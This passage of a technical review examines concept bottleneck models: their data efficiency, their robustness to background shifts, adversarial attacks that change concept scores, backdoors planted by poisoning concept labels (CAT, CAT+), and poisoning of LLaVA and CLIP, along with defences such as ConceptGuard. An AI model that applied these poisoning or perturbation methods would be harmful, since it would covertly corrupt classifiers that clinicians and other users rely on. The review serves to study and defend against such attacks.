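Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They trained linear classifiers on 40 to 10,000 images, using concepts that GPT-4 suggested and CLIP scored. Smaller concept sets did better with few images and larger ones with many. However, they selected the concepts by measuring error on splits of the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 labelled images. The 40-image result therefore probably benefited from many more than 40 labels.

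A concept has to be detectable. If a linear label predictor receives a noisy score for one concept, the weight for that concept shrinks towards zero and the weights for related concepts become biased. A short list of concepts that the detector detects accurately may therefore work better than a more complete list.

### Theories that count different errors

Some theoretical results seem to contradict Koh and colleagues' bound. In *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, Hayashi and Sawada (2023) calculated how far the predictions of linear networks with one middle layer, averaged over all plausible weights, lie from the true distribution. For a bottleneck trained on n examples, this error is about λ/n, where λ = k(M + d)/2 for k concepts, M outputs and d inputs. With ten concepts, 1,000 inputs and one output, λ is 5,005, compared with 500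 for an ordinary network of the same shape.

But their measure includes errors in the concepts as well as the label. Predicting ten concepts from 1,000 inputs, which the ordinary network doesn't have to do, accounts for 5,000 of the 5,005.

*Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2024) proves that supervising only some of the middle units gives an error no higher than supervising all of them. If five of the ten units have no concept labels, λ is at most about 3,003. Most of the drop from full supervision comes from having five fewer concepts to predict, so the result doesn't show that removing concept labels improves label prediction.

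*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* derives a smaller upper bound on the error for models with its compression penalty than for ordinary bottleneck models, but it leaves some terms out of the comparison. Even a complete comparison wouldn't prove that the penalised model makes fewer errors, because either model's actual error could be far below its bound.

### Concept labels without a strict bottleneck

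A model can learn from concept labels without passing its whole prediction through the concepts. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) tests hybrid models, which can also predict the label by another route. In the artificial ConceptShapes images, the researchers controlled how much the concepts revealed about the class. When the concepts revealed nothing, the hybrids did no worse than an ordinary image network. They did best overall when the concepts were informative, though their lead was smaller with five concepts than with nine. On the birds, switching to hard concepts substantially lowered the plain bottleneck's accuracy but barely affected the hybrids.

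Koh and colleagues' multi-task models, which predict the concepts and the label side by side, also had lower task error than the standard models on both datasets. A developer who only wants to save data may therefore prefer one of these designs. The strict bottleneck's restrictions are justified mainly when people will read or correct the concepts.

### Birds on the wrong background

To test robustness, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting each bird out of its CUB photograph and pasting it onto a picture of a place. They paired each species with its own randomly chosen kind of place for training, then shuffled the pairings for testing. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, appear on forest paths in training and in coffee shops at test time, so a model that relies on the forest path to recognise them will get them wrong.

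The table compares the results with those on the ordinary bird photographs.

| Model | Species error, ordinary | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, ordinary | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

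The bottleneck models' error rates were 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the standard model's, although they had been higher on ordinary photographs. The bottleneck models still misidentified the species about half the time.

Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing concepts. Each concept belongs to at least ten species, so "red wing" appears in at least ten kinds of place in training. A concept predictor that relied on scenery would have to learn at least ten unrelated scenes for "red wing", rather than just what a red wing looks like.

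The background still determines every concept in the training set, though, because it determines the species, and concept labels are assigned per species. A network with enough capacity could therefore learn to predict the concepts from the backgrounds. Sharing concepts across species makes this harder but not impossible, which is consistent with the doubling of the concept error.

The protection should be weaker when species that share a concept also share a habitat. Birds with webbed feet mostly appear near water, so a model could use the water to detect webbed feet. A concept that belongs to only one species offers no such protection. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

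### Concepts that carry the background

Waterbirds is a simpler dataset with the same problem. Its two classes are landbirds and waterbirds, and most training images show each class on its usual background. Kim and colleagues trained independent bottleneck models with hard concepts on it, and reported average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing group of images.

| Source of concept labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
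|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| LLaVA | 83.8% | 80.8% |

Even with human labels that covered only bird features, the model was 13 points less accurate on its worst group than on average. With LLaVA's labels instead, average accuracy was almost 15 points lower, but worst-group accuracy was only about four points lower. Kim and colleagues therefore added an optional step in which other vision models check and correct the labels, so the method still needs almost no human work.

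Removing background words from the concept list doesn't always keep background information out of the concept scores. In Kim and colleagues' background test, CLIP's scores for bird features alone still revealed the background. They suggest that CLIP may have learned to associate waterbird features with water during training, and that soft scores can carry more unintended information than hard ones. Their comparison changed both the source of the scores and their form, so it can't separate these two causes.

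In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's linear setting, the bias from a background feature is proportional to the overlap between the feature's direction in CLIP's space and the concept's direction. A concept is free of this bias only if the two directions are perpendicular. A developer can measure the overlap before training, but a sensible concept name doesn't guarantee that it is small.

One study tested this on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by context. In one test, most cats in the training photographs were indoors and most dogs were outdoors, and the researchers varied the size of the imbalance. They checked by hand that no concept described the surroundings. The bottleneck was more accurate than a classifier on the full CLIP vector, with the largest gains when the imbalance was greatest.

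In a second test, the objects appeared in new contexts, such as dogs with shelves after training on dogs with boats or surfboards. The bottleneck model scored higher in all 12 comparisons, usually by more than 10 points. But each test set contained only one of the two classes, so a model that tended to predict that class would score well without being more robust.

### Adapting a model after deployment

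A developer can also adjust a model once the new data arrive. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) introduces CONDA, which adapts both the concepts and the label predictor at test time. The evaluation covers three kinds of shift: image corruption in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, changed contexts in Waterbirds and MetaShift, and natural variation in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

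Different shifts may require changes to different parts of the model. Blur or noise can distort the concept scores even if the correct rule for predicting the label from the concepts stays the same. In a new context, the scores can stay correct while the label predictor's weights become misleading, because a concept that used to go with one class no longer does.

Adaptation can make the model less interpretable, because changing a concept's direction can also change what its score means. Someone should check afterwards that the "red wing" score still tracks red wings. If the new data have no labels, the method also has to rely on assumptions or on the model's own predictions, which may be wrong in the cases that need fixing.

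### Corrections on noisy images

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that correcting concepts is often not especially useful under a shift, even though an expert might still recognise a bone spur in a noisy x-ray that confuses the model. They corrected concepts on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Models with a path around the named concepts gained much less from corrections on these images than on clean ones.

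The cause is that a concept embedding model still computes a concept's vector from the image after a user corrects the concept. When a user marks "red wing" as present, the model switches to its vector for a present concept, but on a noisy image that vector may be unlike anything the label predictor received in training. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. In a plain bottleneck with probabilities, the same correction sets the score to exactly 1, so once the user has corrected every concept, the label predictor gets the same input from a noisy image as from a clean one. In the experiments, the plain model's accuracy on noisy and clean images did converge.

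But plain bottlenecks do poorly when concepts are missing. On a version of the bird task with a quarter of the concepts and no noise, the plain model got 56.5% of species right and the embedding model 74.4%. The researchers' own design, MixCEM, aims for both advantages. It gives each concept a fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", and adds a correction computed from the image:

vᵢ = v̄ᵢ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ(x)

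Here v̄ᵢ is the fixed vector, rᵢ(x) is the part that depends on the image, and H is the entropy of the predicted probability p̂ᵢ. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p̂ᵢ is 0.5. The model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Training also includes a label loss computed from only the fixed vectors and the true concepts, so the label predictor learns to predict labels without the image-dependent parts.

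On clean images with a quarter of the bird concepts, MixCEM matched the embedding model at 74.5% accuracy. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM got 29.7% of species right and the embedding model got 24.1%. Both accuracies are very low, so the design did little to protect uncorrected predictions. Its main benefit came with corrections, when it was up to about 48% more accurate than the embedding model on noisy images from an incomplete version of the animal dataset.

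Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, but it fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA. The researchers attribute these shortfalls to unreliable concept labels in those datasets.

MixCEM's design depends on the model becoming uncertain when an image is unusual. The researchers saw this with noise, but a model that confidently mistakes reeds for a red wing would keep nearly all of the misleading part. On TravelingBirds with the full set of concepts, ProbCBM was more accurate than MixCEM before any corrections. The researchers think this is because ProbCBM uses the same fixed vectors for every image. On the incomplete version, MixCEM beat the intervention-aware embedding model by more than 10 points when every available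 concept was corrected.

These experiments assume that the user always knows the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can't help if the noise also prevents the expert from recognising the concept.

### What a developer can expect

Concept labels are most likely to reduce the number of training examples needed when experts label each example separately and the concepts nearly determine the label, as on the knee x-rays. In CLIP-based models, CLIP supplies the concept scores, so the evidence from them is about saving class labels. It applies only while there is too little data for a direct classifier to catch up.

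To protect against shifts, the developer needs to know which misleading cue is likely to change. If some training images have labels for that cue, the developer can train a classifier to predict it from the concept scores, as Kim and colleagues did with the backgrounds. Accuracy close to chance is a good sign. If the cue is easy to predict, the bottleneck will probably fail along with the standard model when the cue changes. If experts will correct predictions on degraded images, a plain bottleneck is safer when its concepts are nearly complete, and a gated design such as MixCEM is better when they are not.

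## Can a concept bottleneck model be attacked through its concepts?

An attacker looks for the change that does a model the most damage, whereas noise and unfamiliar backgrounds lower its accuracy by accident. An attacker who can alter an input can make the model report the wrong concepts, and one who can alter the training labels can plant a combination of concepts that later makes the model predict a label of their choice. Both attacks have worked in experiments, but the test of the training-label attack skipped a step that a real attacker would have to carry out.

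### The right grade for the wrong reasons

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a model fail. Most attackers try to change the predicted label, but Sinha and colleagues studied an attacker who changes the predicted concepts and keeps the label the same. In their knee example, the score for a bone spur rises sharply while the predicted grade, which is the label, stays the same. A doctor who trusts the score couldn't detect the error from the grade and might prescribe expensive medicine or even surgery for a spur that isn't there.

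This attacker has to alter the image before the model receives it. They also need the model or a close copy, because they find the change by optimising against the model's outputs.

Soft scores make the attack easier. Suppose a bird model scores "red wing" at 0.6, and its label predictor f puts cardinal 1 point ahead of the next species. If the weight for "red wing" is 2 higher for cardinal than for that species, lowering the score to 0.4 reduces the lead only to 0.6. The model still predicts a cardinal, but anyone who counts scores above 0.5 as "present" would conclude that the bird has no red wing.

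Sinha and colleagues tested 500 random images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits with 12 concepts, the CUB birds and the knee x-rays. They skipped images for which the model already got the label wrong or predicted the concepts poorly. The table shows how often they could erase a chosen concept without changing the label. The knee concepts are quantities, so for those they counted shifts of more than 2 units instead.

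| Model | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint, robust training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, robust training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

In the hybrid model, g is trained alone first and then together with f. An ordinary attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4% of concepts in the joint model, so this kind of damage is unlikely to happen by chance.

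Sinha and colleagues expected joint training to be more vulnerable because its concepts are more likely to pick up spurious links to the label. The erasure results support this, although on the birds the gap is not much larger than the variation between runs. On the knees, however, a stronger attack that changed as many concepts as possible at once moved the sequential model's concept values by 1.06 on average and the joint model's by 0.57, so sequential training is not a reliable defence.

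### Training on perturbed images

Their defence is adversarial training. At each step, the method searches for a small change to the training image that makes the concept predictions as wrong as possible, then trains the model to predict the true concepts anyway:

L = L_Y + λ L_C + α max over x̃ of L_C(g(x̃), c)

Here x̃ can differ from the real image x by at most a fixed amount in any pixel, and α weights the extra loss.

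This defence worked very well on the knees, where the average shift under the stronger attack dropped to 0.002 for the hybrid model. It worked less well on the birds, where an attacker could still erase nearly a quarter of the chosen concepts. The attacker could also add false concepts equal to 23% of the original list, compared with 31% for the hybrid model without the defence. The tests used the same kind of small, bounded pixel change as the training, so they give little evidence about other changes, such as a sticker on the object.

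### Changing the label through the concepts

An attacker can also use the concepts to change the label. With a linear f, the distance from a list of concept scores to the point where species t overtakes the predicted species y is

d = (s_y − s_t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖

where s is a species' score and w its list of weights. If y leads by 1.2 and the weight lists differ by a length of 3, a total change of 0.4 in the concept scores is enough. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, proposes a defence called SPECTRA, which adds a training loss that rewards large distances. On 15 bird species, the reported average distance rose from 0.46 to more than 4,200, at a cost of 2.2% in accuracy.

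The second figure can't be the smallest change that alters the label. The model has 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, so any two lists of scores are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model still tells species apart, replacing one bird's scores with those of a bird from another species changes the label, so a change of at most 17.7 is enough. Sridhar's general formula may be the cause, because it solves for all the other species at once and can return a much larger change than necessary. The defence may still help, but this measurement doesn't show how much.

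### Is a bottleneck easier to attack than an ordinary network?

Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, kept more of their accuracy than end-to-end networks under weak and moderate attacks. This finding and the seemingly conflicting one from Sinha's group can both be true, because a model can easily keep its label while its concepts change. In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that Rasheed's group measured the final label, while Sinha's measured the concepts.

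Zhang and colleagues compared a post-hoc bottleneck model with a standard classifier on the same ResNet-50 backbone. They used generated images, which let them shift the whole picture slightly or switch individual concepts on and off. On bird images, the bottleneck model changed its prediction more often than the standard one at every strength of both kinds of change, but only the difference with five switched concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler dataset with ten classes, both models were almost perfectly stable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck changes where a model is sensitive but doesn't make it robust in general.

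### Poisoned concept labels

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then it gives the label the attacker chose. Triggers in image models are often small marks on the picture, but Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, put the trigger in the concept labels instead. Their attack, CAT, sets certain concepts to fixed values in a small share of the training examples and changes the class label of those examples to the target class. A variant, CAT+, chooses the concepts by how strongly they become associated with that class.

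The attacker needs to see all the training data to choose the concepts, but alters the labels of only a small share of it to plant the trigger. The attacker could be a labelling contractor or someone who publishes a dataset. Random labelling errors also damage a model, but they don't steer it towards one class.

The trigger covered 20 of 116 concepts in the bird dataset and 17 of 85 in the animal dataset. The success rate is the share of test examples from other classes that the model assigned to the target class when the trigger was present. Without poisoning, accuracy was 80.7% on the bird dataset and 84.7% on the animal dataset.

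| Dataset | Examples poisoned | CAT, accuracy without trigger | CAT, success | CAT+, accuracy without trigger | CAT+, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2% | 80.4% | 24.4% | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| Birds | 5% | 78.2% | 35.9% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Birds | 10% | 75.0% | 59.3% | 75.5% | 93.0% |
| Animals | 2% | 83.0% | 31.4% | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| Animals | 5% | 80.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% | 45.4% |
| Animals | 10% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 77.0% | 65.3% |

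At 2%, the loss of accuracy on ordinary images is too small to arouse suspicion, but at 10% it is more than 5 points, which a developer with a good baseline would probably notice. The attack's success also varied greatly with the target class.

These rates measure only how f responds once the trigger is in the concept scores, where Lai and colleagues wrote it directly at test time. A real attacker can usually supply only an image, and would need one for which g outputs all the trigger concepts at once. Lai and colleagues describe finding such an image as an open problem and give only preliminary examples. Perturbations like those of Sinha and colleagues might solve it. A dishonest user with permission to correct concepts could enter the trigger by hand.

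### What an inspector would see

Inspecting the training images would not reveal the attack, because it doesn't change them. The altered values are also hard to spot, since each image has more than a hundred concept labels and many labels in real datasets are already wrong. Lai and colleagues used labels that vary between photographs of a species. With class-level labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, a photograph with altered labels would stand out immediately.

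They also asked three computer-vision experts to use the concepts to pick out 30 poisoned examples from a set of 60. The experts' F1 scores were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06, and three runs of GPT-4 with vision scored between 0.61 and 0.65. Labelling every example as poisoned would score 0.67, so neither the experts nor GPT-4 did meaningfully better.

But counting the examples in each class would expose the attack as tested. The birds are spread fairly evenly over 200 species, so 2% of the dataset is about four times as many photographs as one species has. Poisoning that many would leave the target species with about five times as many photographs as each of the others, most of them showing the wrong bird. Poisoning 10% would leave it with about 21 times as many. Lai and colleagues also define a version that alters only examples already in the target class, which would pass this check, but they mainly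 study the version that changes class labels.

### ConceptGuard

*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConceptGuard, a later defence by many of the same researchers. It sorts the concepts into groups with similar names, trains a separate model on each group, and predicts the label by a vote among these models. If a trigger uses concepts from several groups, each model learns only part of it.

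The method comes with a guarantee. A trigger concept can corrupt only the group it belongs to, and a corrupted group can at worst move one vote from the right label to a wrong one, which cuts the lead by two. If N_y models vote for label y and N_l for label l, the vote is safe against a trigger of up to

(N_y − max over l ≠ y of (N_l + [y > l])) / 2

concepts. The bracket is 1 if y comes after l in the list of classes and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the earlier class. With four groups in full agreement, the guarantee covers one trigger concept, or two if the right class wins every tie. Covering the 20 concepts used in the bird attack would take at least 41 groups, with fewer than three concepts each.

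The proof also has a gap because it treats a group without trigger concepts as unaffected. The attack changes class labels too, and every group's model trains on those labels.

In tests, the defence did much better than its guarantee. With 5% of examples poisoned, it cut the success rate of CAT+ from 89.7% to 17.2% on bird images and from 63.8% to 9.2% on animal images. Accuracy without an attack rose by about a percentage point, probably because voting cancels some of the individual models' errors.

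How well the defence works depends heavily on the number of groups, which a defender has to choose without knowing the attack. On the bird dataset, CAT+'s success rate ranged from 17% to 43% when the defence used three to ten groups. On the animal dataset, CAT+ succeeded 5.4% of the time with four groups but 67.5% with five, which is worse than with no defence. With 10% of the bird examples poisoned, CAT+ still succeeded 34% of the time against four groups.

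ConceptGuard also makes correcting concepts less effective, though Lai and colleagues don't discuss this. Each concept belongs to one group, so correcting it can change only one vote. If four models agree, no single correction can change the label. Training also takes more compute as the number of groups grows.

### Are named concepts harder to manipulate?

Prototype-based networks, another kind of interpretable model, classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples, so an explanation might be that this wing resembles that wing. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked two of them. They replaced a bird classifier's stored examples with pieces of car photographs. Accuracy in their best network fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%, although its explanations now compared birds with cars. They also planted backdoors in classifiers for skin lesions and bone x-rays,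 triggered by a small mark in a corner of the image. The mark changed the prediction in 75% to 97% of cases on average, depending on the network and the dataset, and the explanations often didn't highlight it.

Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models are safer because they have no stored examples to swap and a person can compare a named concept with the image. Any shortcut the model takes would at least have to go through a named concept. However, Baniecki and Biecek ran no experiments on bottleneck models, and they overlook CAT when they state that no work on backdoors in these models exists.

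Their argument is strongest when the user checks the scores against the image. A radiologist who sees a high spur score can look for the spur, whereas it is hard to say what a stored image patch is supposed to mean. But the attack of Sinha and colleagues targets these named scores, and a readable false reason may convince a hurried user more than a vague one. Naming the concepts doesn't prevent label poisoning either, though it would make an odd combination of 20 concepts easier to question. Baniecki and Biecek's attack isn't directly comparable with CAT. Both assume full access to the training data, but Baniecki and Biecek's attacker also has full access to the model, while CAT's may alter only a limited share of the training examples. Named concepts seem to make a model easier to audit, but there is no good evidence that they make it harder to attack.

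### Untested routes

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) calls for tests of privacy attacks. In a membership inference attack, for example, someone uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular patient's record was in its training data.

Machine-made concept scores usually come from vision-language models, which attackers can corrupt. In *Shadowcast* (2024), about 50 poisoned samples made LLaVA, which Kim and colleagues used to label concepts, name the wrong politician in more than 95% of test cases. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) covers backdoors in CLIP itself. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a concept bottleneck layer during training to plant errors in a vision-language model, which then runs without that layer. No one has tested whether such errors would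 carry over into a bottleneck model built on the corrupted model.

The risk from a backdoor in CLIP probably depends on the design. LaBo runs CLIP on every new image, so a trigger in the image could change the concept scores directly. The label-free pipeline uses CLIP only during training, so a backdoor would matter mainly if the training images contained the trigger. Checking CLIP's concept labels against a few hundred human ones probably wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because a backdoored model labels ordinary images correctly.

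## Do concept bottlenecks work in reinforcement learning and generative models?

Researchers have also put concept bottlenecks into agents, which output actions, and into generators, which output images or proteins. In simple games, agents with a bottleneck can score about as well as agents without one if they are given accurate concepts. Generators with a bottleneck respond to changed concepts better than the standard alternatives, but in the first tests they still failed to make most of the requested changes.

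### When the output is an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from the rewards it receives. Its policy π maps the current state s, such as a frame of a video game, to an action. A concept-based policy has the same two steps as a classifier, π(s) = f(g(s)), except that f chooses an action instead of a label. Training is usually joint and minimizes L_RL + λL_C, where L_RL is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning method and replaces the label loss.

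A classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own by acting, and they change as it improves. Early in training, an agent in a maze game sees little beyond the first room, so concept labels from those games don't cover later rooms. Someone has to keep labelling states throughout training, and there can be millions of them.

Concepts in an agent also differ from those in a classifier because they have to distinguish states that call for different actions, rather than classes. A concept may only become useful many steps later. For example, the position of a door matters little until the agent has the key.

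### Cooks who watch each other

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained concept bottleneck policies in games with several agents. In one game, two cooks carry tomatoes to a pot and deliver the soup. Each cook sees its own position and orientation and a small window of the kitchen. The concepts include where the other cook is, which way it faces, what it carries and how far the soup has cooked. The labels come directly from the game's state, so no one has to annotate them by hand.

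With λ up to 0.5, the policies earned about as much reward as ordinary ones. Above 0.75 the reward dropped, and at 5 or more it fell to zero in every game except the easiest kitchen, because the concept loss overwhelmed the reward signal. Grupen also tried an approximation of sequential training, in which the reward loss can't change g. In the easiest kitchen, this approximation earned about the same reward as joint training.

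To look for leakage, he replaced all the predicted concepts with true ones in another game, where agents have to clear pollution so that apples grow. The reward fell very slightly, which suggests that the predicted scores carried a little extra information, though far less than in the worst classifiers.

Grupen mostly used interventions to study the agents, not to correct them. He overwrote all of one cook's predictions about the other. The reward collapsed in some pairs, which turned out to have divided the work, with one cook fetching tomatoes and the other delivering soup. It didn't change in other pairs, because each cook was working independently in its own half of the kitchen.

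He then overwrote one concept at a time. For the cooperating pairs, only the other cook's orientation affected the reward. The fixed value might have been unlike anything in f's training data, so he repeated the test with the orientation each cook had most often predicted, and the reward still fell. When he retrained the policies without orientation, they depended instead on whether the other cook was holding soup. Grupen sees this reliance on a single signal as one reason such agents often cooperate badly with new partners.

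### An agent that ignored the ball

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which have two layers of concepts. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second computes relations between these objects, such as distance and speed, from a fixed list of functions. A small neural network learns to choose actions from the relations, and its behaviour is then copied into a decision tree that a person can read. In a skiing game, one branch of the tree steers right when the horizontal distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

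The trees showed that the unguided agent in Pong, the table-tennis game, was positioning its paddle by the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so their heights have a correlation above 99%, and the ball flickers on the screen while the paddle doesn't. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both this agent and ordinary deep agents dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they hadn't revealed this reliance on the opponent.

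A concept bottleneck makes the repair simple. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, and the new agent played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. An expert can remove any object, property or relation in this way.

Deleting concepts doesn't help when the game rewards the wrong behavior. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points. The ordinary agents and the unguided SCoBots scored well without finishing the level. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the young kangaroo, and the agent then completed the level. This reward is easy to define because the distance is already a concept.

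Across nine Atari games, the guided SCoBots scored at least as well as the deep agents, and slightly better on five. The comparison favours the guided SCoBots because experts chose their concepts and sometimes added rewards. On the skiing game, the guided agent received extra rewards for approaching the flags and for speed. It reached human scores, while the deep agents, which had no such help, did worse than random play.

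The agents also didn't have to find the objects in the pixels, because the researchers read them almost perfectly from the game's memory. The experiments therefore tested f much more than g. In a separate test, the researchers hid 5% of the objects and shifted positions by a few pixels, and only the results on Kangaroo got noticeably worse. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) builds a complete agent on the same plan, replacing the assumed object list with components trained without supervision.

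The relations mainly help the tree-based agents. Without them, those agents did worse on six games, while the neural versions did worse on only one. A neural network can subtract one position from another by itself, but a tree can only compare one number at a time with a threshold.

### From millions of labels to a few hundred

Most environments don't report their own concepts, so the labels become the main cost. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, cut the number of labelled states by a factor of 2,000 or more. Their method divides the labelling budget over several rounds. In each round it does the following:

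1. The current policy plays, and the method keeps only a random fraction of the states, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
2. Several concept predictors, trained separately on the labels so far, predict the concepts of these states. The method requests labels for the states on which they disagree most.
3. It trains g on all the labels collected so far, then freezes g and trains f with ordinary reinforcement learning.

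For concepts with categories, the measure of disagreement is

α(s) = 1 − max over c of (1/N) Σᵢ [gᵢ(s) = c]

where N is the number of predictors and the bracket is 1 if predictor i chooses category c. If three of five predictors say that a door is open and two say that it is closed, α is 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0 and a label would probably be wasted.

Ye and colleagues compared the method with a jointly trained policy that received a label for every state. They also removed each of the three ideas in turn. The last four columns show reward as a share of the highest achievable.

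| Game | States labelled | Without a limit | One round only | No thinning of states | No selection by disagreement | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 4 million | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Key and door | 300 | 4 million | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Moving obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

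On Pong, 5,000 labelled states gave almost the same reward as 10 million, but a clearly higher concept error. Every labelled state needs a value for each concept, so the 300 states of the key-and-door game need 3,600 values. One person could provide these in an afternoon or two, but could not feasibly label 4 million states.

Each of the three ideas was essential in one game but made little difference in others. Using several rounds matters most in the pole-balancing game, probably because an unskilled agent drops the pole at once and never sees the states that a skilled agent has to handle.

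The labels in these tests came from the games' code or memory, so they contained almost no errors. When GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model, supplied them instead, the policies reached 83% of the highest reward in the key-and-door game and 88% in the one with moving obstacles, but less than 25% in the other three games. In those three games, GPT-4o had to give exact positions, and in Pong some concepts, such as the ball's speed, can't be judged from one frame. Newer models would surely make fewer mistakes, but they would still need more than one frame to judge speed.

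Another option is to use a model's labels without making the policy depend on them. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses vision models to mark the pixels of the object that a robot arm should handle. The policy learns to reproduce these marks as a side task, and a badly reproduced mark earns a small reward that encourages the robot to explore. This gave the best results on four of five simulated tasks and an 80% success rate on a real arm. But the policy doesn't choose actions based on named concepts, so a user can't correct a concept and see the action change.

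### Choosing concepts by what they decide

A labelling budget goes further if the list of concepts is short. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, choose concepts by asking which states the agent would confuse without them. Their method starts from Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The distance between two states is the largest difference in Q over all actions:

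D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε of a concept set is the largest distance between any two states that have the same concept values. If ε is 0, each action has the same consequences in all states that have the same concept values.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for opening a locked door, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ = 0.9. It can fetch the key, go to the door or try to open it. There are four states and three candidate concepts:

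| State | Has the key | At the door | Lamp is on | Q, fetch key | Q, go to door | Q, open door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| B | no | yes | no | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| C | yes | no | no | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| D | yes | yes | no | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In state A, fetching the key leads to state C, going to the door leads to D, and opening it earns the reward, so the value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The distance between A and B is 0 because being at the door is useless without the key. C is 0.17 from both A and B and 0.19 from D, and D is 0.27 from both A and B.

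If the agent can use only one concept, "has the key" is the best choice. It merges A with B, which is harmless because the best action is the same in both, and C with D, so ε = 0.19. "At the door" and "lamp is on" each merge D with a state that lacks the key, so ε = 0.27 for either one. With two concepts, "has the key" and "at the door" separate all four states and ε drops to 0. Replacing "at the door" with "lamp is on" leaves ε at 0.19, because the lamp only separates A from B.

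Raman and colleagues use an earlier theorem about merged states to limit how much reward the agent can lose:

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here V* is the value of the best policy and V_c the value of the best policy that uses only the chosen concepts. With the key and door concepts, the bound is 0, so the agent loses nothing. With the key concept alone, it is 2 × 0.19 / 0.01 = 38, which is uninformative because the total reward can't exceed 1. But an agent that always takes the same action when the concepts are the same can't both go to the door in C and open it in D, so it never gets the reward. The theorem is informative only when ε is tiny, particularly for long tasks with γ close to 1.

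Checking every possible set of concepts would take too long, so the method solves an optimisation problem over states sampled from play. It uses Q values from an ordinary agent trained beforehand. If those values are wrong by at most δ, the chosen set's ε is at most 4δ above the best possible. But in their experiments, Raman and colleagues dropped one of the problem's constraints because it was too restrictive, and added a requirement to separate most pairs of states that require different actions. Their proof that the method finds the smallest ε therefore doesn't cover the version they tested.

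They tested it on four games and a simulator of insulin dosing for diabetes, keeping a quarter of the candidate concepts. With perfect concept predictors, it beat the best of three simple selection rules by 159% on balancing a pole, 44% on insulin dosing, 28% on the key-and-door game and 5% on boxing, but did poorly on Pong. With imperfect predictors, it was the best or close to it in all four games. Its selection also gave the best results when half of the concepts were corrected, by 40% on the pole and 87% on the key-and-door game, but by only 4% on Pong and 0.5% on boxing.

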